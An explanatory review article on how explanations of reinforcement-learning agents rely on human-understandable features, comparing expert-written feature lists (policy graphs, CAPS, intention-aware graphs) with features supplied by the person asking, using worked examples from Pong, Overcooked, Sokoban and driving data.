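# Human-understandable features for explaining agents' policies: chosen by experts or learned automatically

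## What abstract features are and why explanations of agents use them

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated course of drug treatment, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why the agent took a particular action. Explanations therefore tend to use abstract features, which are properties of a situation that a person can put into words, such as "door open" or "ball moving left". Many papers call them concepts. A person or program must choose which features an explanation may use, and if the feature that drove the behaviour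 is left out, the explanation can sound convincing but be false.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's overall behavior, its behavior over one particular stretch of time, or a single action in a single situation. Abstract features are used in all three kinds of explanation.

### Policies and values

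Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later.

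A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a sum over all future steps, which written out term by term is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \text{, follow } \pi \,\right]$$

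where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. The action value, or Q-value, is the same sum with the first action fixed. The agent takes action a now, whatever its policy prescribes, and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \text{, take } a \text{, then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

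Raman and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. An agent lives on a ring of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and can step left, step right or stay. Each step that begins in cell 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1, and steps that begin in cell 2 or 4 earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays in cell 1 forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the Q-value of staying. If it steps right instead and acts optimally afterwards, it collects 1, then nothing in cell 2, then 1 at every step as it stays in cell 3. The Q-value of stepping right is therefore 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, which is 0.9 lower than that of staying.

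### From pixels to predicates

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth across the screen, and a player scores when the opponent misses. An agent that learns from the screen usually receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale, so each state consists of 28,224 numbers. The agent needs several frames because one frame does not show which way the ball is moving.

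Suppose the ball travels as follows over three frames, with positions in pixels and heights counted from the bottom of the screen.

| Frame | Ball, across | Ball, height | Middle of paddle, height | Ball speed | Ball above paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 76 | 72 | unknown | true |
| 2 | 64 | 73 | 72 | 5 | true |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 5 | false |

Ball position, paddle height and ball speed are features. Computing speed requires two frames. Between frames 1 and 2, the ball moves 4 pixels across and 3 down, so it travels 5 pixels. The last column holds a predicate, a feature that is either true or false in a state. It comes from comparing two heights and leaves out almost all other information. The ball is 4 pixels above the middle of the paddle in frame 1 and 1 pixel above it in frame 2, but the predicate has the same value in both.

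Some piece of code has to produce these values from the raw state. That code is called a feature detector (papers often say "concept predictor"), and it may be a few handwritten lines or a trained classifier. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds built by hand for Atari games. One filters the screen by colour. In Pong, colour is nearly enough, but the opponent's paddle and the scores have the same colour, so the detector also checks position, since paddles appear only between the white borders. The other kind reads the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what each byte stored, the researchers tracked objects on the screen while people and agents played, correlated the objects' positions with the bytes, and also altered bytes to see what changed in the picture. Detectors that had learned to find objects from images did less well. On Pong, two of them scored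 10.7 and 87.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, while the memory reader scored 94.3. Because detectors make such errors, an explanation can be based on wrong feature values.

Objects alone are often not enough. In Pong, for example, the right move depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) therefore adds a layer of relations. Its system, SCoBots, starts from each object's category, position, size, colour and orientation, and applies a fixed set of functions to these properties, including distance and speed.

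### What pixels leave unanswered

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface built around three questions people ask an agent: why it took this action, why it did not take another, and when it takes this action in general. A list of 28,224 brightness values is not an answer to any of them. For games that agents play from the screen, researchers usually explain a decision with a saliency map, a picture of which pixels mattered to it. One way to make the map is to blur or mask a patch of the frame, measure how much the network's output changes, and colour the patch accordingly. Another is to trace the calculation back through the network's layers.

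A saliency map describes a single frame. Explaining when an agent takes an action requires a condition that holds across many frames, which a stack of heatmaps does not provide. Explaining why it did not take an action requires saying what would have had to be different, and a bright patch around the ball does not show whether the ball was too high or too fast. People fill the gap with their own stories. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested one of the best-known of these, which is that agents playing Breakout, a game where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The saliency map did light up around the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the map should also light up around a mirror-image tunnel on the other side of the wall, but when the researchers mirrored the wall, the pattern did not carry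 over.

Atrey and colleagues also searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some of the others were unfalsifiable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Saliency maps are still used, and more careful use can make them more informative. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the warning about making up stories after the fact. Their method adds up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to a named object, such as a paddle, and follows the totals through training. They also test what the agent does when the picture changes. This lets them measure which objects an agent relies on, but somebody still has to choose the vocabulary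 by naming the objects in advance.

Agents are difficult to explain in a further way that image classifiers are not, because an agent's action changes what it encounters next and the reason for the action may lie many steps ahead. Raman and colleagues mention Minigrid, a family of grid-world puzzles, where the location of the door is useful only if the agent can first get the key. Two states can look alike and give the same immediate reward but call for different actions. Research on features for agents therefore compares states by their Q-values, which reflect these later consequences.

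### What a list of features cannot express

An explanation's feature list contains the features it is allowed to use. States that share the same values on every listed feature form one abstract state. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, treat this grouping as a function that maps each original state to an abstract one. Ten true-or-false features allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, abstract states, but fewer occur in practice because some combinations are impossible, such as the ball being both above and below the paddle.

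An explanation that uses only the listed features cannot distinguish between states in the same group. On the ring of four cells, the predicate "the cell's number is even" groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so one sentence can describe the best policy: stay in odd cells and move on from even ones. The predicate "the cell's number is divisible by three" instead groups cells 1, 2 and 4. The agent should stay in cell 1 but leave the other two, so any rule about the group is wrong for at least one cell. An agent that sees only this predicate also does worse. Raman and colleagues give its reward as 9.1, compared with 9.5 with the even-number predicate.

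Outside toy environments, almost no two states are exactly alike, so Abel and colleagues allow states to be grouped when their Q-values differ slightly. The abstraction error is the largest such difference within a group, and it limits how much reward an agent can lose by using the grouping.

### Explanations after training and built-in explanations

Explaining an agent after training doesn't change the agent. Mishra and colleagues, for example, train a decision tree, a branching chart of questions about features, to predict the action that the agent's policy picks in each state, then use the tree to explain the agent. The tree's fidelity is how often it predicts the agent's action correctly. High fidelity is desirable, but Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such an explanation still describes the approximation rather than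 the original policy. They warn in particular against explanations that are plausible but invalid, because these increase people's trust in an agent without justification.

The alternative is to build a policy that can act only on the listed features, as in SCoBots. The detector passes objects to the relation functions, a small neural network learns to choose actions from the resulting features, and the researchers then convert that network into a decision tree, which plays the game. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as, or better than, agents trained on pixels, but the researchers gave them object positions from OCAtari instead of making them find the objects.

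The terms for this distinction vary. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for what someone does to a model afterwards, while Saulières speaks of intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. A missing feature has different effects in the two cases. A policy restricted to a poor list of features tends to play worse, which somebody may notice. If the agent is explained after training, a missing feature makes the explanation worse without changing how the agent plays. A built-in explanation can still be unreadable, though. Glanois and colleagues observe that a simple model cannot be understood part by part if its inputs are complicated engineered quantities, and that nobody can follow a very deep decision tree.

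### Complete, minimal, biased and ambiguous lists

A Pong agent might move up when the ball is above its paddle, move down when the ball is below, and otherwise stay still.

A feature list is *complete* if it separates every pair of states that the policy treats differently. That is, g(s) ≠ g(s′) whenever π(s) ≠ π(s′), where g(s) denotes the values of the listed features in state s. The single predicate "ball above paddle" is incomplete for this agent because it doesn't distinguish "below" from "level", and the agent acts differently in those two cases. Adding "ball below paddle" completes the list. Raman and colleagues also state a stricter condition, which requires the list to separate states whose Q-values differ even if the chosen action is the same. They need it to guarantee how well an agent that uses only the listed features will perform.

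A complete list is *minimal* if removing anything from it would make it incomplete. The two predicates just named form a minimal list, but adding a third about the score would make it non-minimal. There can be more than one minimal list. For example, "ball above paddle" and "ball level with paddle" also form one, and would give differently worded explanations of the same behaviour. An explanation of a single action can also be minimal. "The ball is above the paddle" is sufficient for moving up if the agent moves up in every state where it holds. "The ball is above the paddle and the score is tied" is then also sufficient, but not minimal.

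A list of features is *biased* if it systematically favours some accounts of the agent's behaviour over others. Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If a list has six features of the ball and none of the opponent, every explanation drawn from it will be about the ball, even for an agent like this. The list may still seem complete in ordinary play, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

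A feature is *ambiguous* if its name can be read in more than one way, or differently from how the detector computes it. "Ball close to paddle" could refer to straight-line, horizontal or vertical distance. SCoBots have a separate function for each, and a reader who sees only "close" may pick the wrong one.

### Who chooses the list

In the oldest practice, experts who know the domain or wrote the agent's code choose the features. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes earlier explanations of robots' behaviour based on "important program state variables" that the operator specified. In SCoBots, an expert can remove features that a game does not need, such as colour in Pong. The person who asks for the explanation can also choose the features, because they know which words make sense to them and what they want to find out.

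Raman and colleagues object that choosing features by hand takes expertise and time and does not guarantee how well the resulting agent will perform. They propose using an algorithm to select a small subset from a larger list of candidates, which papers call a concept bank. To find candidates automatically, researchers can have a language model propose them or look for them inside the agent's own network. Delfosse and colleagues choose not to rely on features learned without human labels, because such features are not guaranteed to match any concept a person has.

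## The case for features written by experts

Supporters of expert-written features want to use what experts already know instead of having a program rediscover it from data. For example, someone who has programmed a delivery robot knows that it matters whether the robot is carrying a part, and that the colour of the floor probably does not matter. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) points out that experts are more likely to guess which properties of an environment influence an agent, so they need fewer attempts to arrive at a good feature list.

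An explanation also has to use words that both sides understand the same way. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that is used to find differences in an agent's actions and produces the features "sugar high" and "sugar low", separated by an arbitrary threshold. A doctor who reads "sugar high" would assume the usual clinical threshold and could be wrong. An expert who writes the feature can use the clinical threshold instead.

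People can also check an expert's list of features before anyone uses it. Several of the studies below use a cooking game in which one feature describes the state of a pot. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak et al., 2024) defines four values for this feature. The pot is "off" if it holds no onions, "waiting" if it holds fewer than three, "cooking" if it holds three and its timer is below 20, and "finished" once the timer reaches 20. An empty pot fits both "off" and "waiting", so the code has to check for "off" first. A reader can notice this overlap without running an agent, but couldn't if the feature existed only as a pattern of activations in a neural network.

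### From a question to an answer

Most of the later methods build on *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). Hayes and Shah were interested in teamwork between people and robots. People and robots have no common language for plans and reasons, and reading a robot's code may not help, especially if the robot learned its behaviour by statistical methods.

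In their system, a programmer must mark the variables and functions in the robot's code that matter, so that the system can record them as the robot works and learn which actions the robot takes in which states. The programmer must also write predicates, each a few lines of code, and attach to each one a phrase that people will eventually read, such as "I have the part".

People can then ask when the robot does something, what it does in a certain situation, or why it didn't do something they expected. Four functions turn the question into an answer:

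1. One matches the question to a template and picks out the action or situation it mentions.
2. The next looks up the recorded states that the question is about.
3. Another searches for a short logical combination of predicates that is true in those states and false in the others.
4. The last puts the attached phrases together into a sentence.

Suppose an imaginary delivery robot has three predicates, and its records contain six states. Someone asks, "When do you move north?"

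| State | Has the part | South of the delivery area | Battery low | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | move north |
| 2 | true | true | true | move north |
| 3 | true | false | false | put the part down |
| 4 | false | true | false | move east |
| 5 | false | false | false | move south |
| 6 | false | true | true | move east |

The robot moves north in states 1 and 2. Their full descriptions differ only in the battery, so the search merges them into "has the part and is south of the delivery area", which covers none of the other states. Both conditions are needed, because "has the part" alone also covers state 3, and "south of the delivery area" alone also covers states 4 and 6. The answer is therefore "I move north when I have the part and I am south of the delivery area."

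If the robot also moved north in state 4, joining predicates with "and" would no longer be enough. The shortest correct answer would be that the robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and either has the part or has enough battery.

For this search, Hayes and Shah use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) point out in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* that the algorithm's running time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Three predicates allow 8 full descriptions of a state, and 20 allow more than a million.

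Hayes and Shah tested the system on three tasks: delivering parts in a grid world, balancing a pole on a cart, and inspecting parts. The controllers used hand-written conditional rules, a table of learned values or a deep neural network. They report that the system gave informative descriptions of the robots' behaviour and helped non-experts diagnose faults. According to Domènech i Vila and colleagues, Hayes and Shah checked the generated sentences against sentences written by human experts, which depends on the domain and works only if such experts are available. The comparison is also a weak test of the vocabulary, because an expert who overlooks the same variable as the programmer will write the same sentence.

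### Graphs of abstract states

Each of these answers covers a single action or situation. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* introduces Abstract Policy Graphs, which show a whole policy at once. Each node is an abstract state, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it takes the agent from one abstract state to another. An algorithm groups states into these nodes, but it can only distinguish states by the features it receives.

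The algorithm first groups the recorded states by the action that the policy takes in them. In each group, it then calculates how much each true-or-false feature matters to the value of a state:

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states in which the feature is false and true, respectively, and p₀ and p₁ are those states' shares of the group. The algorithm picks the feature with the largest absolute importance and uses it to split the group in two. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a chosen threshold.

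For example, suppose a feature is true in half of a group's states, and the average value is −2 where it is true and −6 where it is false. The difference is 4 and the square root is 0.5, so the importance is 2. This is above the threshold of 1 used in the experiments, so the algorithm splits the group. If the feature were true in only one state out of a hundred, the same difference would give an importance of about 0.4, and the algorithm would not split the group. The formula can therefore give low importance to a distinction that rarely comes up but matters a lot when it does.

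After a split, the feature has the same value throughout each half, so it cannot matter there again. A recorded transition can therefore go through at most as many splits as there are features, and the algorithm recalculates the importance of every feature after each split. In the worst case, doubling the number of features quadruples the calculation time, while doubling the number of transitions only doubles it.

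The test environment was PrereqWorld, an invented production task in which the agent has to make items that require other items. Each feature is true if the agent has a certain item, so 15 items give 32,768 states. The algorithm correctly judged whether a feature was important more than 93% of the time when given 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when given 80%. The graphs also stayed small as the number of states grew from 32 to over a billion. However, the task suits the method unusually well because the supplied features describe each state completely. If an environment lacks true-or-false features, somebody has to construct them first.

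The nodes of these graphs also lack labels in ordinary language. CAPS, short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, adds them. McCalmon and colleagues published the method in 2022, and Liu and colleagues extended it a year later. CAPS asks the user for predicates, such as "the car is moving fast", and records fewer than 500 time steps of the agent's behaviour. It then groups the recorded states with a clustering algorithm that builds a decision tree. Cutting the tree at different heights gives graphs of different sizes, and CAPS chooses the height that minimises the sum of three quantities:

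$$\text{value error} + \text{average action entropy} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes}$$

The value error measures how badly the graph predicts the values of its nodes. Entropy measures unpredictability, and is zero for a node if the agent takes the same action in all of that node's states. The constant λ sets the penalty for a large graph.

CAPS forms the nodes first and then labels them. A node's label includes each predicate that is true in more than a chosen share of the node's states. The user must also specify which predicates cannot be true together, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly", and CAPS joins these with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated, and otherwise with "or".

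Liu and colleagues introduced the threshold because Hayes and Shah's method drops a predicate if it is false in even one of the states concerned. For one node of a pole-balancing agent, that method gave no explanation, while the CAPS label described an upright pole and a cart that was on the left or in the middle and moving left or right. The label is only a modest improvement, because "moving left or right" excludes nothing but a stationary cart, and the threshold allows a label to be false of some of the states it covers.

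The labels can be more informative than this. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to reach the top of a hill. The list for this task has ten predicates, five for the car's position and five for its velocity. The resulting graph shows that the car alternates between accelerating left, accelerating right and not accelerating at the bottom, and mostly coasts once it is high on the left slope.

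CAPS adds labels last, so a user's choice of predicates doesn't affect the accuracy of the graph's transitions. A graph can therefore predict the agent's behaviour well even if its labels leave out the reason for it. Liu and colleagues see adding labels last as an advantage over an earlier method that grouped states by hand-made features. In their user study, non-specialists read CAPS graphs much better than two older kinds.

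### Policy graphs with hand-written features

Domènech i Vila and colleagues start with a hand-written list of features. They convert every recorded state into values of those features and treat each combination of values that occurs as a node. They then count how often the agent takes each action at each node and where it ends up. The result, called a policy graph, makes explanations easier to check because the researchers can turn it back into an agent. This agent, called a surrogate, looks up its current node and picks an action according to the probabilities recorded there.

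The first example is Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The features say whether the pole is falling, stabilising or standing up, which way the cart is moving, where it is, and whether it is stuck. The original agent kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of attempts, the surrogate based on these features in 78.16%, and an agent that acted at random in none.

The two agents did not always behave alike, though. The surrogate failed more often in the first 50 steps, and the correlation between the two agents' cart movements was only 0.26, compared with 0.55 for their effect on the pole. Equal success rates are good evidence that the features are enough for the task, but weaker evidence that the graph describes how this particular agent does it.

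The cooking game, Overcooked-AI, is harder. Two agents share a kitchen, put onions in pots, wait for the soup, and deliver it. The list has ten features, which the researchers call predicates although most have more than two values. Two say what the agent and its partner are holding, one describes the pot, one gives the partner's direction, and six say where things are. These allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8, or 37,324,800, combinations. The researchers recorded 1,500 games of 400 steps each, so the graph can contain at most 1.6% of the combinations. Many combinations can never occur, but the agent may still enter a state missing from the graph. The surrogate then uses a recorded state that differs in one feature, or acts at random if there is none.

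The six location features contain a good deal of expert knowledge. Each gives the next action on the quickest route to an object, so "Pot: left" means that the agent should step left to get to the pot, wherever the pot is. This keeps the list short, but it also puts part of the solution to the game into the features before anyone has observed the agent.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues adapted Hayes and Shah's three questions to these graphs. They left out the search for a short combination of predicates, so the answer to "When do you interact?" for one agent is a list of 159 states. They suggest that a small sufficient set of predicates would make such answers much easier to analyse. To explain why an agent did not take an action, the program lists how the state differs from similar states in which the agent would have taken it. In one case, the researchers themselves could not tell from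 the answer why the agent had gone left instead of up.

### Comparing feature lists

Experts can disagree about which features to include, or try several lists. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compared four lists for the game Overcooked. The basic list contains what the agent holds, the state of the pots, and the next step towards each object. The other three add what the partner holds, where the partner is, or both.

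They evaluated each list in two ways. First, they measured entropy in bits. Action entropy is 0 if a graph predicts the agent's next action with certainty, and 1 if it leaves two equally likely actions. World entropy is the same measure applied to what happens after the action. Adding features usually lowers action entropy but raises world entropy, because the agent could end up in more states. Second, they ran a surrogate and compared its reward with the original agent's.

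The table gives their results for an agent trained to cooperate with an imitation of a human player. The original pair earned an average of 251.26 in the Simple kitchen and 107.99 in the Random 0 kitchen.

| Feature list | Simple: action entropy | Simple: world entropy | Simple: change in reward | Random 0: action entropy | Random 0: world entropy | Random 0: change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
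| Basic | 1.46 | 0.52 | −60.96 | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| + what partner holds | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.66 | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| + where partner is | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.26 | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| + both | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.36 | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

In the Simple layout, every added feature helped. In Random 0, a counter separates the agents, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the other. The surrogate earned no reward there unless its features included the partner's position. Adding what the partner held did not change the reward, yet it lowered action entropy more than adding the partner's position did. Choosing between these two features by action entropy would therefore have produced a surrogate that earned nothing. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also warn that when a surrogate earns more than the original agent, the graph may have captured a different policy.

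They explain the weakness of entropy with an imaginary traffic light. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red, and green is rare. It always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and picks at random among the other three directions on red. A feature that separates green from the other colours is enough to represent the best policy, while one that separates only red is not. Yet they report an action entropy of 0.89 for the useful feature and 0.71 for the other. Because red comes up often and green is rare, entropy gives more weight to the agent's harmless randomness on red than to its decision to go up on green.

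To take account of what matters, they ask a person to propose *desires*. A desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there. For example, the agent fulfils the desire to serve soup if it interacts with the serving counter while it holds soup and faces the counter. The agent's *intention* in any other state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

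The sum runs over all paths p from state s to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. If the agent has an 80% chance of reaching the serving counter with soup, and then serves it 90% of the time, its intention to serve is 0.72. The researchers attribute an intention to the agent only if this number reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. They report how much of the time the agent has an attributed intention, which they call interpretability, and how likely the agent is to fulfil an attributed intention, which they call reliability.

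With the basic list, one agent in Random 0 had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. In Simple, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, since they spent most of the game apparently idle. An agent that acted at random also fulfilled its attributed intentions with high certainty, but it had them less than 0.1% of the time, so the certainty has to be considered together with how often an agent has an attributed intention.

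These measures and the reward test give different results for which list is best. For the agent in the table, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues would choose one of the two simplest lists in Simple based on intentions, but the longest list does best on the reward test. In Random 0, the four lists have nearly the same intention scores, although two of the surrogates earned no reward. The researchers conclude that no list is best in every category. They recommend looking for periods in which the agent has no attributed intention, or has one that it does not fulfil, and then revising the features or the desires. In one game, they found an 80-step period this way, in which the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner did not pass.

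### Eleven features for a car

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nuScenes, a collection of recordings of a car in city traffic. It uses 830 scenes, each about 20 seconds long and sampled twice a second, and describes each sampled moment with eleven features.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
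| Velocity | stopped, slow, medium, high |
| Steering | forward, left, right |
| Position in lane | aligned, opposite, centre, none |
| Progress along the lane | start, middle, end, intersection, none |
| Action at next intersection | left, right, straight, none |
| Stop area nearby | stop sign, yield sign, yield when turning, none |
| Crosswalk nearby | yes, no |
| Traffic light nearby | yes, no |
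| Pedestrian nearby | yes, no |
| Two-wheeled vehicle nearby | yes, no |
| Other relevant objects nearby | yes, no |

The definitions behind these names are specific. For instance, an object counts as "nearby" only if the front camera detects it, at least 60% of it is visible, and it is on the road or in a car park. Parked vehicles do not count. Such rules are easy to inspect, and they show how many decisions an expert makes when defining a single feature.

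The researchers also wrote a list of safe desires, such as keeping to the lane or stopping for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with 92.0% certainty that the car would fulfil it. Keeping to the lane accounts for most of that 75.7%. They could attribute an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6% of cases. For unsafe desires as a whole, the figures were 6.2% and 85.9%.

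Montese and colleagues tried several feature lists and chose this one because it was optimised for these same metrics and kept the number of states manageable. Its eleven features allow 122,880 combinations, compared with about 33,200 recorded moments. This is a reasonable way to choose a list, but it makes the reported percentages weaker evidence for the list, and the paper gives no figures for the rejected lists. The desires also influenced the choice, since the features have to be able to express them.

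The explanations revealed some problems in the data. At night, the car never showed an intention either to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. The researchers suggest that its visual system may have missed the signs, people may have mislabelled them, or the night scenes may come from areas without any. In another scene, the car began to change lanes earlier than its calculated intentions suggested. This mismatch arose because the dataset's map omits a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road. The feature for the car's position in its lane was therefore wrong at the start of the scene, even though its definition was clear.

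In the same scene, another vehicle cut in and the car braked. The program's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of increasing that intention by 0.008. The researchers think the real purpose was probably to avoid an obstacle or make an emergency stop, but neither was on their list of desires.

### The cost of writing the list

These methods automate the grouping of states or the wording of answers, but they all need a vocabulary supplied in advance. In Hayes and Shah's method, a programmer marks variables and writes predicates. Abstract Policy Graphs start from given features, and CAPS needs predicates and information about which ones exclude each other. PolicyExplainer, the question-answering interface by Mishra and colleagues, assumes that users already understand the agent's state features.

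The researchers differ on how serious this is. Liu and colleagues say CAPS requires minimal user intervention, and writing the ten short phrases for Mountain Car is indeed little work. But that environment has only two variables, position and velocity, and its predicates are simple ranges of these. Montese and colleagues list the extensive domain knowledge their features and desires required as a limitation of their study.

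Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that policy graphs do not work out of the box and that finding a good representation of states is critical. They think non-experts can also write the features, with more rounds of testing and revision. They advise researchers to store the original states in full, because the features may need to change if the questions or the person asking them change. They expect the most difficulty in environments where the agent sees images, and in games such as chess, where even the best automatic simplification would lose information that an explanation needs.

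## The case for features supplied by the person asking

An explanation based on an expert's precise feature list can still be unclear to a reader who thinks about the task in other terms. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this a vocabulary mismatch. They propose that the person asking should supply the features and that the system should be required to answer in those terms, whatever it uses internally.

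In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make the general case for getting features from people, because they doubt that abstractions a system forms for its own efficiency will match the ones people use. They argue that if a system does not explain itself in people's words, people must either learn to read its internal representations or rely on raw material such as videos and highlighted images. Learning the representations would require people to adapt to the machine, and comparing recordings becomes too much work once a task takes many steps. They leave open whether an AI system needs human-like symbols for its own reasoning.

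### Comparing two plans

The method in *Bridging the Gap* answers one kind of question: why the agent chose its plan over another that the person had in mind. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent has to get past a skull to reach a key. Its plan is to jump over the skull, and the whole plan costs 20. The person might suggest walking straight on to the left instead, or attacking the skull. (The real game has no attack, so the researchers added one for the example.)

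The system tests the suggested plan, called the foil, in its own model of the game. Walking left fails because the skull is in the way, while attacking works but costs far more than the agent's plan. If the foil were at least as good as the agent's plan, the system could adopt it. Otherwise, it looks for a fact that shows the foil's flaw. For walking left, the fact is a missing precondition (a condition that must hold for an action to work), namely that there must be no skull on the left. For attacking, it is a lower bound on the cost, which is at least 500 when there is a skull on the left.

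The features in these answers are predicates that the person supplied, perhaps after watching the agent or playing the game. The system trains a feature detector for each predicate, using example states where it is true and others where it is false. It then collects more states by taking a limited number of random actions from some point in one of the two plans. What it learns therefore applies to states near those plans and may not hold elsewhere in the game.

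### Finding the missing precondition

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the researchers' version, the player can push boxes only after turning on a switch. Suppose someone asks why the agent walked to the switch instead of pushing the box at once, and supplies four predicates. All four are false in the state where the push fails, so any of them could be the missing precondition. The system then tries the push in sampled states. A precondition must be true whenever the action works, so the system rules out every predicate that is false in a state where the push worked.

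| Sampled state | Push works | Switch on | Box beside a wall | Player in top row | Box next to target | Struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | true | false | true | true | box beside a wall |
| 2 | no | false | true | false | true | nothing |
| 3 | yes | true | true | false | true | player in top row |
| 4 | yes | true | false | true | false | box next to target |

State 2 rules nothing out, because a push can fail for many reasons. After state 4, "switch on" is the only possible precondition left, so the system answers that the push failed because the switch was off. If several preconditions are missing, the system reports only one, since research on everyday explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers.

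The system searches for conditions that must all hold, so it has trouble with alternatives. If a push worked with either the switch on or a key in hand, each predicate would be false in some state where the push works, and the system would reject both. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add combined predicates such as "switch on or key in hand", which a computer can generate from the person's list.

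### When no predicate is left

If the person had never noticed the switch and had supplied only the other three predicates, the same four states would have eliminated all three. The push must have failed for some reason, so an empty list means that the reason is not among the person's predicates, and the system signals that the list is incomplete. The timing is useful because the person who might supply the missing predicate has just asked a question and is still there.

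But it can be a false alarm. If a detector misses the switch even once in a state where the push worked, the system rules out the right answer. This happened to Sreedharan and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge, although every detector was correct on at least 98.57% of test states.

A surviving predicate also doesn't prove that the list is complete. If sampling had stopped after state 3, "box next to target" would have survived along with "switch on", and the system could have reported either. More samples correct that mistake, but a predicate that always accompanies an unlisted precondition will survive any number of samples, as a proxy for it. The search also tests only one action near two plans, so a list that works for one question may fail for another.

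This test also differs from completeness as defined earlier, which concerns states that the policy treats differently, whereas the search finds what the task requires. The search can explain why the foil is worse, whether or not the agent rejected it for that reason. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task, and they warn that if it does not, the explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

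Research on classifiers offers a broader test of a list that users have labelled. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a score for how much of a model's accuracy the listed features can account for:

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{\text{best accuracy using only the listed features} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

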